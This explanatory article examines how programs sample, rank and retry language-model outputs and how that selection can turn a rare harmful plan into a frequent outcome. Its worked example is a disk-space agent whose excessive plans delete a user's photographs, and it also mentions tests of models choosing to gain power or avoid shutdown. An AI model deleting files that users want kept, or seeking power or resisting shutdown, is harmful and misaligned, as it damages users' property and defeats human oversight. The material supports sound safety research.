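# Can a Language Model Tell That Its Output Is One of Many Being Sampled, Ranked and Retried?

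## How do programs sample, rank and retry a model's outputs?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given piece of text. Most people use one in a chat window, where each question gets a single answer. Much other software sends the model the same request many times and keeps the best result, or checks each result and asks again until one passes. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, classify such methods as test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on an answer when the model is used, typically without changing the model permanently. The user then sees an output that was selected without the involvement of the model that wrote it. Whether the model could know about that selection depends on what information it and the surrounding program exchange.

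A *call* is one request to a model together with the output it returns. The *prompt* is all the text the model receives in that call. The *orchestrator* is the program that makes the calls, evaluates the outputs and determines what happens next. When it can choose among several outputs, each is a *candidate*. The *selector* is whatever scores or checks the candidates, such as a software test, a second model, a person or a measured quantity.

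### Inside a single call

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. As teaching material from the University of New Mexico describes it, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the step repeats until the output ends. Because every step includes a random draw, a prompt determines only a probability distribution over the outputs the model might write, called the model's *policy* for that prompt. Two calls with the same prompt are two draws from the same policy and can produce different outputs.

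A setting called temperature controls how much the sampled tokens vary. The model gives each possible token i a raw score z_i, and the token's probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature. Lowering T shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more even, but neither changes the tokens' order from most to least likely. In an example from Neo4j, a database company, three possible next words have probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at 2 they are 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%.

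Drawing many outputs is worth the money only if they differ, but the practice depends less on temperature than it used to. According to Real Python, a site for programmers, Anthropic accepts no temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, which usually gives plenty of variety. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero.

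A call also leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, meaning that a program has to send the whole history with each request to continue a conversation. A chat assistant that seems to remember a remark from ten minutes ago is rereading it in a transcript. The program assembles that transcript and can alter it, and Anthropic notes that the earlier "assistant" turns need not have come from the model.

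Since November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, developers have been able to try a variant where Anthropic's servers store the conversation and the program sends only the new messages. This changes where the transcript is kept, but the model still begins each call with its training and the text in its context window, which is the text it can refer to while writing. An earlier attempt can influence a later one only if a program puts it in the prompt or leaves it somewhere the model can look.

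### Four loops

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. An agent is a model whose orchestrator runs the commands it writes and adds the results to the next prompt. The agent writes a plan listing the files to delete, and the orchestrator calculates how much space the plan would free before deleting any files.

In parallel *best-of-n*, the orchestrator sends the same prompt n times and collects n plans. The selector scores each plan by how much space it frees, and the orchestrator carries out the top one. The orchestrator sends nothing back to the model, and no call contains the other candidates, their scores or the number n. The calls may all run at the same time.

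*CIPHER* (Heuillet and Peddiraju, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent from Amazon Web Services that uses a similar loop. The agent draws ten plans for each question, executes three or five of them and merges the results. In the baseline version, all ten calls get the same prompt. The researchers compared four ways of choosing which plans to execute. One was a random draw, two favoured a spread of dissimilar plans, and in the fourth a judge model read all ten and returned the numbers of those it preferred. The best of the three deliberate methods beat the random draw by 0.44 of a percentage point. The planning model received the same prompt under all four methods.

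Heuillet and Peddiraju also tried adding the plans already sampled to each new call, so that the model would produce something different. The later calls then do contain plain evidence of sampling. Accuracy rose by only 0.19 points, which could easily be chance, and the calls could no longer run in parallel, so a developer has little reason to prefer this version.

A program can leave its scoring rule out of the prompt, as well as the scores. *Output Refinement*, part of the documentation for DSPy, a Python library for building programs around language models, contains a program that calls a model up to fifty times for a summary of a text. Its scoring function favours summaries of about 75 words, and with the example's settings a summary passes if it has between 63 and 87 words. The request mentions only a text and a summary, so a model that writes 200 words breaks a rule that isn't in its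 input.

That program makes its calls one after another and stops at the first summary that passes, so it resembles a second kind of loop, the *blind retry*. In a blind retry, the orchestrator checks an output and, if it fails, calls the model again with the same prompt. The same DSPy module does this when the check is pass or fail. In another example, it asks for the capital of Belgium up to three times, stopping when an answer is one word long. DSPy runs each attempt at temperature 1.0 to encourage variety, and gives each a new ID so that the library doesn't return the stored answer from the previous attempt. With blind retries, the disk-space agent's orchestrator would throw away a plan that frees too little space and request another without mentioning the first.

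An *informed retry* adds information about the failure, ranging from a one-line notice that the last plan fell short to the whole failed output with an error log. DSPy also has a module for this, Refine, described in its *Built-in module variants*. After a failed attempt, Refine makes a separate model call that takes the attempt's inputs and outputs, along with the source code of the scoring function, and returns advice. The next attempt gets this advice in an extra input field. The model making that attempt therefore sees advice written with access to the scoring code, but not the code itself. Refine also leaves no sign of the advice in the final record of the run.

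CIPHER retries in this informed way when its code fails. One model drafts the code for a step of the analysis, the program runs it, a second model examines the code and the logs, and a third edits the draft. This loop can repeat up to three times. Heuillet and Peddiraju report that 86.9% of steps succeeded at the first attempt on a benchmark of closed-ended questions, and 59.7% on a benchmark of open-ended ones. By the second retry, at least 99% had succeeded on both benchmarks, and at most 1% of steps reached the retry limit.

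A step counts as a success here if its code runs, whether or not the answer is right. Even the best of the 48 configurations in the study answered only 82.5% of the closed-ended questions correctly. The figures are also per step, and a plan has several steps. If steps failed independently, a five-step plan would need at least one retry about half the time on the first benchmark and more than nine times in ten on the second. Retries are therefore routine for such a system, though each one is usually short. It is unclear how far these rates apply to other agents, since they come from a single system running one plan at a time on two sets of questions.

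### Ralph, or memory in files

The fourth loop starts the model afresh each time but lets its files accumulate. Geoffrey Huntley published the best-known version in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (July 2025), naming it after the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. It is one line of shell script that feeds a file of instructions to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish, and repeats indefinitely. Each pass is a full session of many model calls and begins with an empty context window. The instructions are to read the specifications and a prioritised to-do list, pick the most important item, implement it, run the tests, update the list and commit the changes to git, which stores the code's history.

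Huntley's reason for starting over is that a context window holds only about 170,000 tokens and results get worse as it fills up. Each pass starts without the previous one's reasoning, so Huntley has the agent leave notes for later passes explaining why each test exists. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, calls Ralph the purest case of a general rule: because the model retains nothing between runs, whatever has to last belongs on disk. Others have since adopted the pattern, including the Apache project that maintains *spec-loop*. Its build loop also uses a fresh context and a fixed prompt, but the project keeps people involved and turns each work item into a separate proposal for review.

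In such a loop, the model can often infer from the files that earlier passes have run, but whoever runs the loop controls which files it finds. Huntley reports deleting the to-do list several times, and when the agent has left the code broken, one option he considers is a git command that discards the changes. If a restart erases everything the failed pass wrote, the next pass starts with the same prompt and the same files, so it is a blind retry regardless of the loop's design.

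Anthropic released its own version as a plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code, in December 2025, according to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026). The plugin installs a script that runs whenever a session is about to end. The script blocks the exit and feeds the original prompt in again, leaving the files and git history in place. This repeats until Claude outputs a phrase the user chose in advance or reaches a limit on the number of iterations, according to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* listing, which shows 196,527 installs. By default there is no limit, according to a copy of the plugin's instructions on the code-hosting site GitCode.

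The two versions look alike to a user but give the model different information. The plugin repeats the prompt inside the current session, so the earlier turns usually remain in the context and the model can see that the same request has arrived again. The model can't see this repetition in Huntley's loop. Dex, an early user of the technique, was disappointed by the plugin for this reason, because the original was meant to split the work into small pieces with independent context windows. Some users of the plugin also reveal the loop in the prompt. The plugin's instructions suggest telling the model what to do if the task is still incomplete after 15 iterations.

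| Loop | What the next call can read | What stays with the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel best-of-n | The same prompt as every other call | The other candidates, their scores, n, the winner |
| Blind retry | The same prompt as the first attempt | The failed output, the result of the check, the number of attempts |
| Informed retry | The prompt plus an error, a hint or the failed output | Anything it leaves out, often the scoring code or the count |
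| Ralph, original | The same prompt, plus files and git history | The earlier sessions, and any work that someone has rolled back |
| Ralph, Anthropic's plugin | The repeated prompt, the session so far, files and git history | The script's decision to block the exit |

Real systems mix calls with and without feedback. CIPHER samples its plans without feedback and repairs its code with feedback, so only some calls within a single task contain evidence of a loop.

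### The disk-space example

Most selectors are simple. Macedo classified fifty loops from a public catalogue by the main kind of check each one uses. Half use a deterministic test, such as whether a program exits without an error, and another fifth apply a fixed rule to the text. A model acts as judge in 22%, and a person does the main checking in just one loop. Macedo acknowledges that one catalogue doesn't represent everything in use, but the preference for mechanical checks makes sense. They are fast, take little compute and give the same result every time, although they measure only what somebody thought to measure.

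The disk-space agent shows where that can lead. Its orchestrator compares the gigabytes each plan would free with the user's target, or with what the other plans would free. It has no information about which files the user cares about. Suppose 97% of the plans the model writes for this prompt are modest ones that miss the target, such as clearing out caches and old installers. Another 1% are just as modest but happen to meet it. The remaining 2% also meet the target, and free more space than any modest plan, but they delete things the user wants kept, perhaps a folder of photographs with no backup.

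In 98 calls out of 100, the model shows *per-call restraint*, a disposition to keep each output moderate or within limits, so someone who read its outputs one at a time would think well of it. Every candidate comes from the same policy, and harmful and harmless plans come from the same prompt. Yet the plan that gets carried out can be harmful far more than 2% of the time, because the selector scores plans higher for the same feature that distinguishes the harmful ones.

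If a model had evidence that its plans were being ranked by how many gigabytes they would free, it might write them differently. For instance, it might list only items it could confirm were disposable, or state that the target can't be reached without deleting personal files. It would need that evidence while writing the plan, but the orchestrator does its counting, ranking and discarding outside every call, and in two of the four loops it sends nothing back.

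## Does restraint in each call survive selection among many?

In the disk-space example, 2% of the agent's plans are excessive, meaning they delete things the user wants kept. The share of excessive plans among those the orchestrator carries out depends on how many plans it draws, what the selector measures, and whether the program ranks a batch or retries until one passes.

### From a rare plan to a common outcome

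Let p be the probability that a single call produces an excessive plan. If the calls are independent, all n plans are modest with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one is excessive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If any plan is excessive, an excessive plan wins the ranking, because in the example every excessive plan frees more space than any modest one. With p = 2% and n = 50, the orchestrator therefore carries out an excessive plan 1 − 0.98^50 = 63.6% of the time. With ten plans, the number that the data-analysis agent from Amazon Web Services draws, it would do so 18.3% of the time.

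Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that best-of-n returns any given output. For an output y, let F be the probability that a single call scores no higher than y, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n returns y with probability F^n − G^n. F^n is the probability that all n candidates score no higher than y, and subtracting G^n removes the cases where they all score lower. The middle terms cancel when these probabilities are summed over consecutively ranked outputs, so the formula also works for a group of them. The modest plans that meet the target rank above the bottom 97% and below the top 2%, so one of them wins best-of-50 with probability 0.98^50 − 0.97^50, or 14.6%.

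If the selector instead ranked plans that delete personal files last, selection would make excessive plans rarer. An excessive plan could win only if all n candidates were excessive, which happens 0.04% of the time with two draws. Developers often use best-of-n this way, with a score that rewards good behaviour.

Suppose a program retries until a plan meets the target, then accepts that plan. Let q be the probability that a call produces an excessive plan that meets the target, and s the probability that it produces a modest plan that does. In the example, q is 2% and s is 1%. The probability that the program accepts an excessive plan on attempt k is (1 − q − s)^(k−1) × q, because the first k − 1 attempts must all fail. Summing over all k, the probability that the accepted plan is excessive is q/(q + s), or two thirds.

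| Plan | One call | Best-of-10 | Best-of-50 | Retry until the target is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, misses the target | 97% | 73.7% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Modest, meets the target | 1% | 8.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| Excessive | 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 66.7% |

Two thirds of accepted plans are excessive whatever the limit on attempts. The limit changes how often a run ends with an accepted plan, from 8.7% of runs with at most three attempts to 78.2% with at most fifty.

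The share depends only on the ratio of q to s, so a model that wrote both kinds of passing plan half as often would do just as much damage per accepted plan. The difficulty of the target can change that ratio a great deal. If a higher target cut s to 0.1% and left q unchanged, 95% of accepted plans would be excessive. If a lower target let 90% of calls produce a modest plan that passes, the share would fall to 2.2%, about the same as in a single call.

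### How much selection can add

The percentages in the example are invented, but two bounds hold for any policy and any score. An output can win best-of-n only if at least one of the n calls produced it, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability in one call. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. It follows that seeing one winning output can multiply the odds that a selection took place by at most n.

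Best-of-50 selection can make a rare output almost 50 times as likely. An excessive plan with a probability of 0.01% per call wins 0.499% of the time if it always ranks first. At 2% per call, the increase is only 32-fold, because a batch of fifty often contains more than one excessive plan and only one can win.

Let w be the pass rate, the probability that a single output passes the check. Retrying until an output passes divides the probability of each passing output by w and reduces the probability of each failing output to zero, so no output becomes more than 1/w times as likely. In the example, w is 3%, so retrying makes the excessive plans about 33 times as likely, raising their probability from 2% to 66.7%.

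A developer chooses n, but w depends on how hard the check is for this model on this prompt. If one output in a thousand passes, the factor is 1,000, and that number doesn't appear in the program's settings. Limiting the number of attempts helps, though it doesn't change the accepted share. With at most three attempts, a run is at most three times as likely to end with a given output as a single call is to produce it.

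### Quantilizers and satisficers

AI safety researchers have proposed agents that limit how hard they pursue a goal, and the same bounds apply to these agents. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed one such design, the quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, f. An agent that always took the top-ranked action might choose something strange and destructive, but a quantilizer rarely does if such actions are rare in its starting distribution.

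Taylor's guarantee has the same form as the bound for retries. Sampling from the top fraction f multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/f. Expected cost is the sum of probability times cost over all actions, so it also grows by at most a factor of 1/f if no cost is negative. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected cost of the starting distribution, and one that samples from the top 1% has at most a hundred times. According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep expected cost within this bound.

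A blind retry loop that accepts only outputs above a fixed score is a quantilizer, with the model's own policy as the starting distribution and f equal to w. The disk-space loop samples from the top 3% of plans. Taylor's guarantee applies to it but is no use, because it allows the starting rate of 2% to grow by a factor of 33. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives the intuition behind the condition that fails here: people who specify a goal may forget some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The disk-space score measures only gigabytes, so it leaves out a mistake that this model makes fairly often.

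Suppose the starting distribution is much safer, and only one plan in 10,000 deletes the photographs. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 raises this to at most one in 1,000. If an orchestrator then draws fifty plans from the quantilizer (n = 50) and keeps the one that frees the most space, the limit becomes n/f = 500 times the starting rate, or 5%. The agent still meets its specification in every call, because Taylor's tenfold limit applies to each sample separately.

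The factors also multiply across decisions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this compounding is one reason. If a harm requires two particular choices and the agent quantilizes each separately with f = 0.1, the two factors of 10 can make the harm 100 times more probable. An orchestrator that keeps the best of 50 candidates at each of three steps can make a particular three-step sequence up to 125,000 times more probable.

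A satisficer aims only to reach a threshold. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of an agent that is satisfied once it expects at least nine paperclips. Armstrong argues that such an agent may be as dangerous as a maximiser, because one easy way to reach the threshold is to rewrite itself as a maximiser. A commenter objected that an agent whose utility stops rising at the threshold has no reason to do this, and Armstrong replied that they were using different definitions.

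Another comment on the post points out that the definition doesn't settle which of several acceptable options the agent takes, a gap that matters more for selection. Suppose the user wants to free 20 gigabytes. In 98% of calls the agent's plan frees between 20 and 30 gigabytes, and in 2% it frees 200 by deleting the photographs. A program that accepts the first plan to reach 20 gigabytes will choose one that deletes the photographs 2% of the time, but a program that ranks fifty plans by gigabytes freed and takes the top one will do so 63.6% of the time. The program around the agent does the maximising, so this can happen without the agent rewriting itself.

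The developer could cap the score at the target and break ties at random, which would bring the share of excessive plans back to 2% in this version of the example. It would help much less in the original version, where only 3% of plans reach the target and best-of-50 would still return an excessive plan 52% of the time.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) replaces the threshold with a set of acceptable values for several quantities, such as ten pieces of fruit at no more than a euro each. Its algorithm computes a policy whose expected totals fall inside the set. That guarantee applies to the average over the policy's random draws, and selecting among the draws changes the average. Suppose an agent's plans free anywhere from 10 to 30 gigabytes, with every amount equally likely. The average is 20, which is inside a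 user's range of 15 to 25, but if the plan that frees the most is chosen from every fifty, the average rises to 29.6. A limit on each individual output would still hold after selection, because if no plan can free more than 30 gigabytes, the chosen one can't either.

### Rates measured in real models

To apply the formulas to a real model, a developer needs its per-call rates, and ordinary tests are too small to detect low ones. For example, holding best-of-50 to a 1% chance of an excessive plan requires a per-call rate of about 0.02%. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took far more samples than ordinary tests do. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small safety-trained models, 10,000 times each at a temperature of 1.0, and used a judge model to score the answers.

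They also collected one answer per request by taking the most probable token at every step. For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% of requests got a harmful answer this way, and 74.0% got at least one in 10,000 samples. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%, and those for Llama-3.2-1B were 16.6% and 99.5%. A harmful answer among the samples becomes the outcome only if a selector picks it.

With 10,000 samples per request, the judge's errors add up too. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The actual judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so its error rate there must have been lower, but the rate may differ between models. For the other 82% of requests, finding no harmful answer in 10,000 samples means the true rate is probably below 0.03%, so the chance of a harmful answer among 50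 samples is probably below 1.5%.

Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

A failure rate averaged over many prompts can't be used directly to calculate how often best-of-n sampling will draw at least one failure, because failure rates can differ between prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each output as an independent trial. In a calibration run with 100 samples per prompt, a small Gemma model failed in 5.5% of outputs at a temperature of zero and 7.6% at 1.0. If every prompt had a 7.6% failure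 rate, fifty draws per prompt would produce at least one failure 98% of the time, but if 7.6% of prompts always failed and the rest never did, they would produce failures on only 7.6% of prompts, the same as one draw.

Real failures seem to lie between these extremes. Broadwater's main comparison tested four models on about 225 prompts, with three draws from each model per prompt at a temperature of zero. In 81.7% of the model-prompt pairs, no draw failed, and a few pairs accounted for most of the failures. Further draws, up to 100 per prompt, exposed occasional failures in pairs that had shown none in the first three. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing underestimates risk. Such testing does undercount the prompts that can fail, but it is less clear that it underestimates the average failure rate, which small samples estimate noisily but without bias.

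Uneven rates have the opposite effect when the calls go to different prompts. If prompt i has rate p_i, the chance of at least one failure when each prompt is run once is 1 minus the product of the (1 − p_i). For a given average rate, this chance is lowest when all the rates are equal. Suppose one of fifty disk-space tasks always gets an excessive plan and the others never do. The average is still 2%, but running each task once is certain to produce an excessive plan, compared with a 63.6% chance if every task had the same rate. Yet for a task picked at random, drawing fifty plans and keeping the largest gives an excessive result only 2% of the time.

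The prompts with the highest rates therefore matter most to a developer with many users, and a small test will usually miss them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict those rates from smaller samples in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, take the ten highest, and transform each probability p to −log(−log p). The transformed values lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. They extend this line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

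Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also found that the chance of at least one failure across all prompts can be high even when no single prompt has a high failure rate.

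In a second test, closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts from a pool of 100,000 that assigned it various jobs and personalities. They then asked it multiple-choice questions where one option was, for example, to gain power or avoid shutdown. The predicted worst-case probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. However, the questions were synthetic, and the method assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones.

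Even a small change in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. At that rate, a batch of fifty answers is almost certain to contain a harmful one. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings produced harmful answers much sooner. A developer who measures p for one phrasing therefore learns little about p for another.

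### Identical draws and fixed restraint

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n also assumes that the draws are independent. Separate calls with the same prompt at temperature 1.0 come close to this because they share no memory, but calls at temperature zero often don't. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text with every seed on 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%.

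If all fifty plans are identical, the selector has no real choice, so the chance of an excessive winner is p, the same as in one call. If the plans partly overlap, the chance is between p and the formula's value. A program that makes the plans differ more, for instance by showing each call the earlier plans, can raise the chance above the formula's value. The chance still can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate calls, a limit that holds whether or not the draws are independent.

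The argument may also fail because the prompt alone can determine whether the model complies. A judge labelled each of Larsen's outputs as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of prompts got the same label in all twenty runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than sixteen of its twenty labels agreed. By that measure, 89.3% of the 112 prompts about copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the difference is large. It suggests that training has fixed the model's response only where the boundary of what it should help with is clear, and has left it to chance elsewhere.

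Twenty runs can't establish that a rate is zero. An output with a 10% chance per call will be missing from all twenty runs 12% of the time. Angell and colleagues tested the same Llama model with other requests and another judge, and most of their requests eventually got a harmful answer. Sampling at a temperature above zero gives every possible output some probability, unless the program cuts off unlikely tokens, but that probability can be tiny. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one request to Phi-4 at 5 × 10^−12 per draw. An estimate that low is rough, but if it is close, 10,000 draws would raise the chance to only about one in 20 million.

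Resampling doesn't weaken such restraint. The fiftieth blind retry starts from the same prompt as the first, so it has the same p, whereas a person who hears the same request fifty times may give in. If the disk-space agent's policy almost never lists a file it hasn't confirmed to be disposable, the ranking program chooses among fifty acceptable plans, and the retrying program may reach its limit with no plan to carry out. An informed retry, however, can change p because it changes the prompt.

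## Can a candidate detect a selection that happens after it is written?

Suppose the disk-space agent's prompt contains no retry note, score or earlier plan, and the orchestrator sends the prompt either once or fifty times. In the second case, the orchestrator ranks the fifty plans only after the model has finished writing them. A short proof shows that nothing inside a call then distinguishes the two cases.

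### Why the output carries no evidence

Let x be the prompt, y an output and π the model's policy, so that π(y | x) is the probability that one call produces y. Assume that the model, the prompt and the sampling settings are the same whatever n is. In ordinary parallel sampling, as Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations*, write out formally, the probability of each new token depends only on the prompt and on the tokens already in that sample. Fifty candidates therefore have the joint probability π(y₁ | x) × … × π(y₅₀ | x). Summing over everything the other 49 might contain leaves π(y | x) for the remaining one, so for any n

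P(y | x, n) = π(y | x).

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable some evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. For the output y, this ratio is π(y | x)/π(y | x) = 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of n = 50 after seeing y equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio, so seeing y doesn't change them.

The result also applies to any reasoning the model writes and any activation inside it, since these depend on the same prompt and tokens. If a model writes "this is probably one of many samples" in 30% of single calls, it also writes that in 30% of the calls in a batch of fifty. The result applies to blind retries too, since every attempt starts from the same prompt.

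The agent also can't learn anything from noticing that its own plan is extreme, because each call has a 2% chance of producing an excessive plan, whether there is one call or fifty. Someone who reads the plan that the orchestrator carried out can learn more. That plan is excessive 63.6% of the time under best-of-50 and 2% of the time under a single call, which gives a likelihood ratio of 31.8, or about 3.5 nats. If 10% of requests use best-of-50 and the rest use one call, an excessive plan should raise the reader's probability of n = 50 from 10% to 77.9%. A modest plan that misses the target should lower it to 2.4%.

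The proof fails if candidates can influence one another while the model writes them. Dong and colleagues built such a system, called Bridge, by adding 2.8% to 5.1% more parameters to existing models. At each step, the samples that share a prompt exchange information, so the next token in one depends on the tokens in all of them. A sample generated alone receives no such information, so its distribution can differ from that of one sample among fifty. A developer has to add these connections deliberately.

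Computer arithmetic creates a much smaller exception. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which affects rounding. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same text, both by itself and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores. Running the text by itself twice changed nothing. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such effects also shift token probabilities at temperatures above zero, mostly for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

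This is poor evidence about n. A batch can include requests from other users, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the same request may land in a different batch each time, so the batch size partly reflects how busy the server is. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64. To use the effect, a model would need to compare its scores with the ones it would have computed alone, and it doesn't have those scores.

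### Counting calls instead of requests

A model's training or prompt may still give it information about how programs generally use it. Suppose that 10% of requests use n = 50 and the rest use n = 1. Out of 100 requests, the ten with n = 50 produce 500 calls and the other ninety produce 90.

| | Requests | Calls | Outputs carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| n = 50 | 10 | 500 | 10 |
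| Share with n = 50 | 10% | 84.7% | 10% |

A randomly chosen call therefore has an 84.7% chance of belonging to a multi-sample run, although a randomly chosen request has only a 10% chance of being one. Similarly, most students at a school can be in large classes even if most classes are small. If the model stated a probability of 84.7% in every call, it would be well calibrated across all calls. The reader in the earlier example was right to start from 10%, because each request yields one plan to carry out.

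If a fraction r of requests use n calls each and the rest use one, multi-sample runs account for rn/(rn + 1 − r) of all calls. With n = 50, that share is a third when 1% of requests use 50 calls and a half when about 2% do. Blind retries also add calls. With no retry limit, the disk-space loop whose plans pass 3% of the time makes an average of 33 calls per request. If a tenth of requests used that loop, it would account for 78.7% of calls.

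These rates can differ between kinds of prompt. If a developer draws fifty solutions to a hard programming problem but only one birthday greeting, the prompt is evidence about n. This is consistent with the proof, which compares different values of n for the same prompt.

### A single request

Now suppose there is only ever one request. The orchestrator makes fifty calls with a probability of 10%, and otherwise makes one. There is no long run of requests to count, and two principles from anthropic reasoning, the philosophical study of what observers can infer from their own existence, give different probabilities that a call is one of fifty. An observer here can be anything that estimates probabilities from evidence, so a call can be one whether or not models are conscious.

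Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the self-sampling assumption, one should reason as if one were a random member of all the observers in some reference class. If the class is the calls made for this request, every member has the same prompt, so having that prompt is certain whether n is 1 or 50. The evidence therefore doesn't favour either value, and the probability of n = 50 stays at 10%.

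The self-indication assumption weights each hypothesis by its prior probability times the number of observers who would share one's evidence. The weight is 0.1 × 50 = 5 for n = 50 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for n = 1. The probability of n = 50 is then 5/5.9, or 84.7%, the same as in the count of calls.

Philosophers usually debate this using the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Neal (2006) examines at length in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with a drug that erases her memory of the first awakening. When she wakes, self-sampling over her own awakenings gives heads a probability of 1/2, and self-indication gives it 1/3.

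The argument for 1/2 is that Beauty has learned nothing, since she was certain to wake at least once, just as the orchestrator was certain to make at least one call. Self-indication can also produce extreme conclusions. In Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher, two theories of the universe are equally plausible on ordinary evidence, but one predicts ten intelligent species and the other ten trillion. A philosopher who accepts self-indication would consider the second a trillion times more likely, and almost no experiment could change that. A candidate reasoning this way would give odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of its orchestrator making a billion calls, even if the prior probability was only one in a million. This is less troubling for calls than for universes, because computing costs money, so very large values of n should start with very low probabilities.

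Neal favours 1/3 and supports it with a bet. Each time Beauty wakes, she can accept a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Over many repetitions of the experiment, accepting would make money, as it should if heads has a probability of 1/3. But it makes money because tails lets her win twice, and it would lose money if only one bet per experiment counted. How a candidate should act on these odds therefore depends partly on how many of the candidates' choices take effect.

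A stronger argument concerns what happens when Beauty learns that it is Monday. If she gave heads a probability of 1/2 beforehand, ordinary updating raises it to 2/3, even though the coin is fair and the experimenters might not toss it until that evening. The problem is worse with fifty calls. If a candidate starts with a 10% probability that n = 50 and learns that it is the first call, it should lower that probability to 0.2%, because a random member of a batch of fifty is unlikely to be the first. Yet the orchestrator might make the first call before drawing its random number, and the chance that the draw will lead to 49 more calls is 10%. Self-indication gives this answer, because it starts at 84.7% and the same information lowers that to 10%.

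A defender of self-sampling can avoid this by changing the reference class. In the chapter *Observation Selection Theory* of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom applies self-sampling to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's existence, and allows observer-moments with importantly different information to belong to different classes. A candidate that knows it is first would then be in its own class and would keep the original 10%. Neal objects that the choice of reference class reflects no belief about the world, so it shouldn't affect anyone's beliefs about the world.

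The choice of reference class greatly affects the answer. Suppose the class also includes 1,000 calls that the model handles for other people. The probability that a random member has this prompt is then 50/1,050 if n is 50 and 1/1,001 if n is 1. Self-sampling now gives n = 50 a probability of 84.1%, which approaches 84.7% as the number of other calls grows. Neal makes the same point about Beauty, whose answer moves towards 1/3 when the class includes other people's awakenings. For a model that handles very many requests, self-sampling therefore gives 10% only if the class excludes nearly all of the model's calls.

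Neal also tests each principle by asking whether a companion with the same information would agree. Beauty's companion is a prince whom the experimenters wake on both days, however the coin lands. If he finds Beauty awake, ordinary updating gives him a probability of 1/3 for heads, and Beauty has no information that he lacks.

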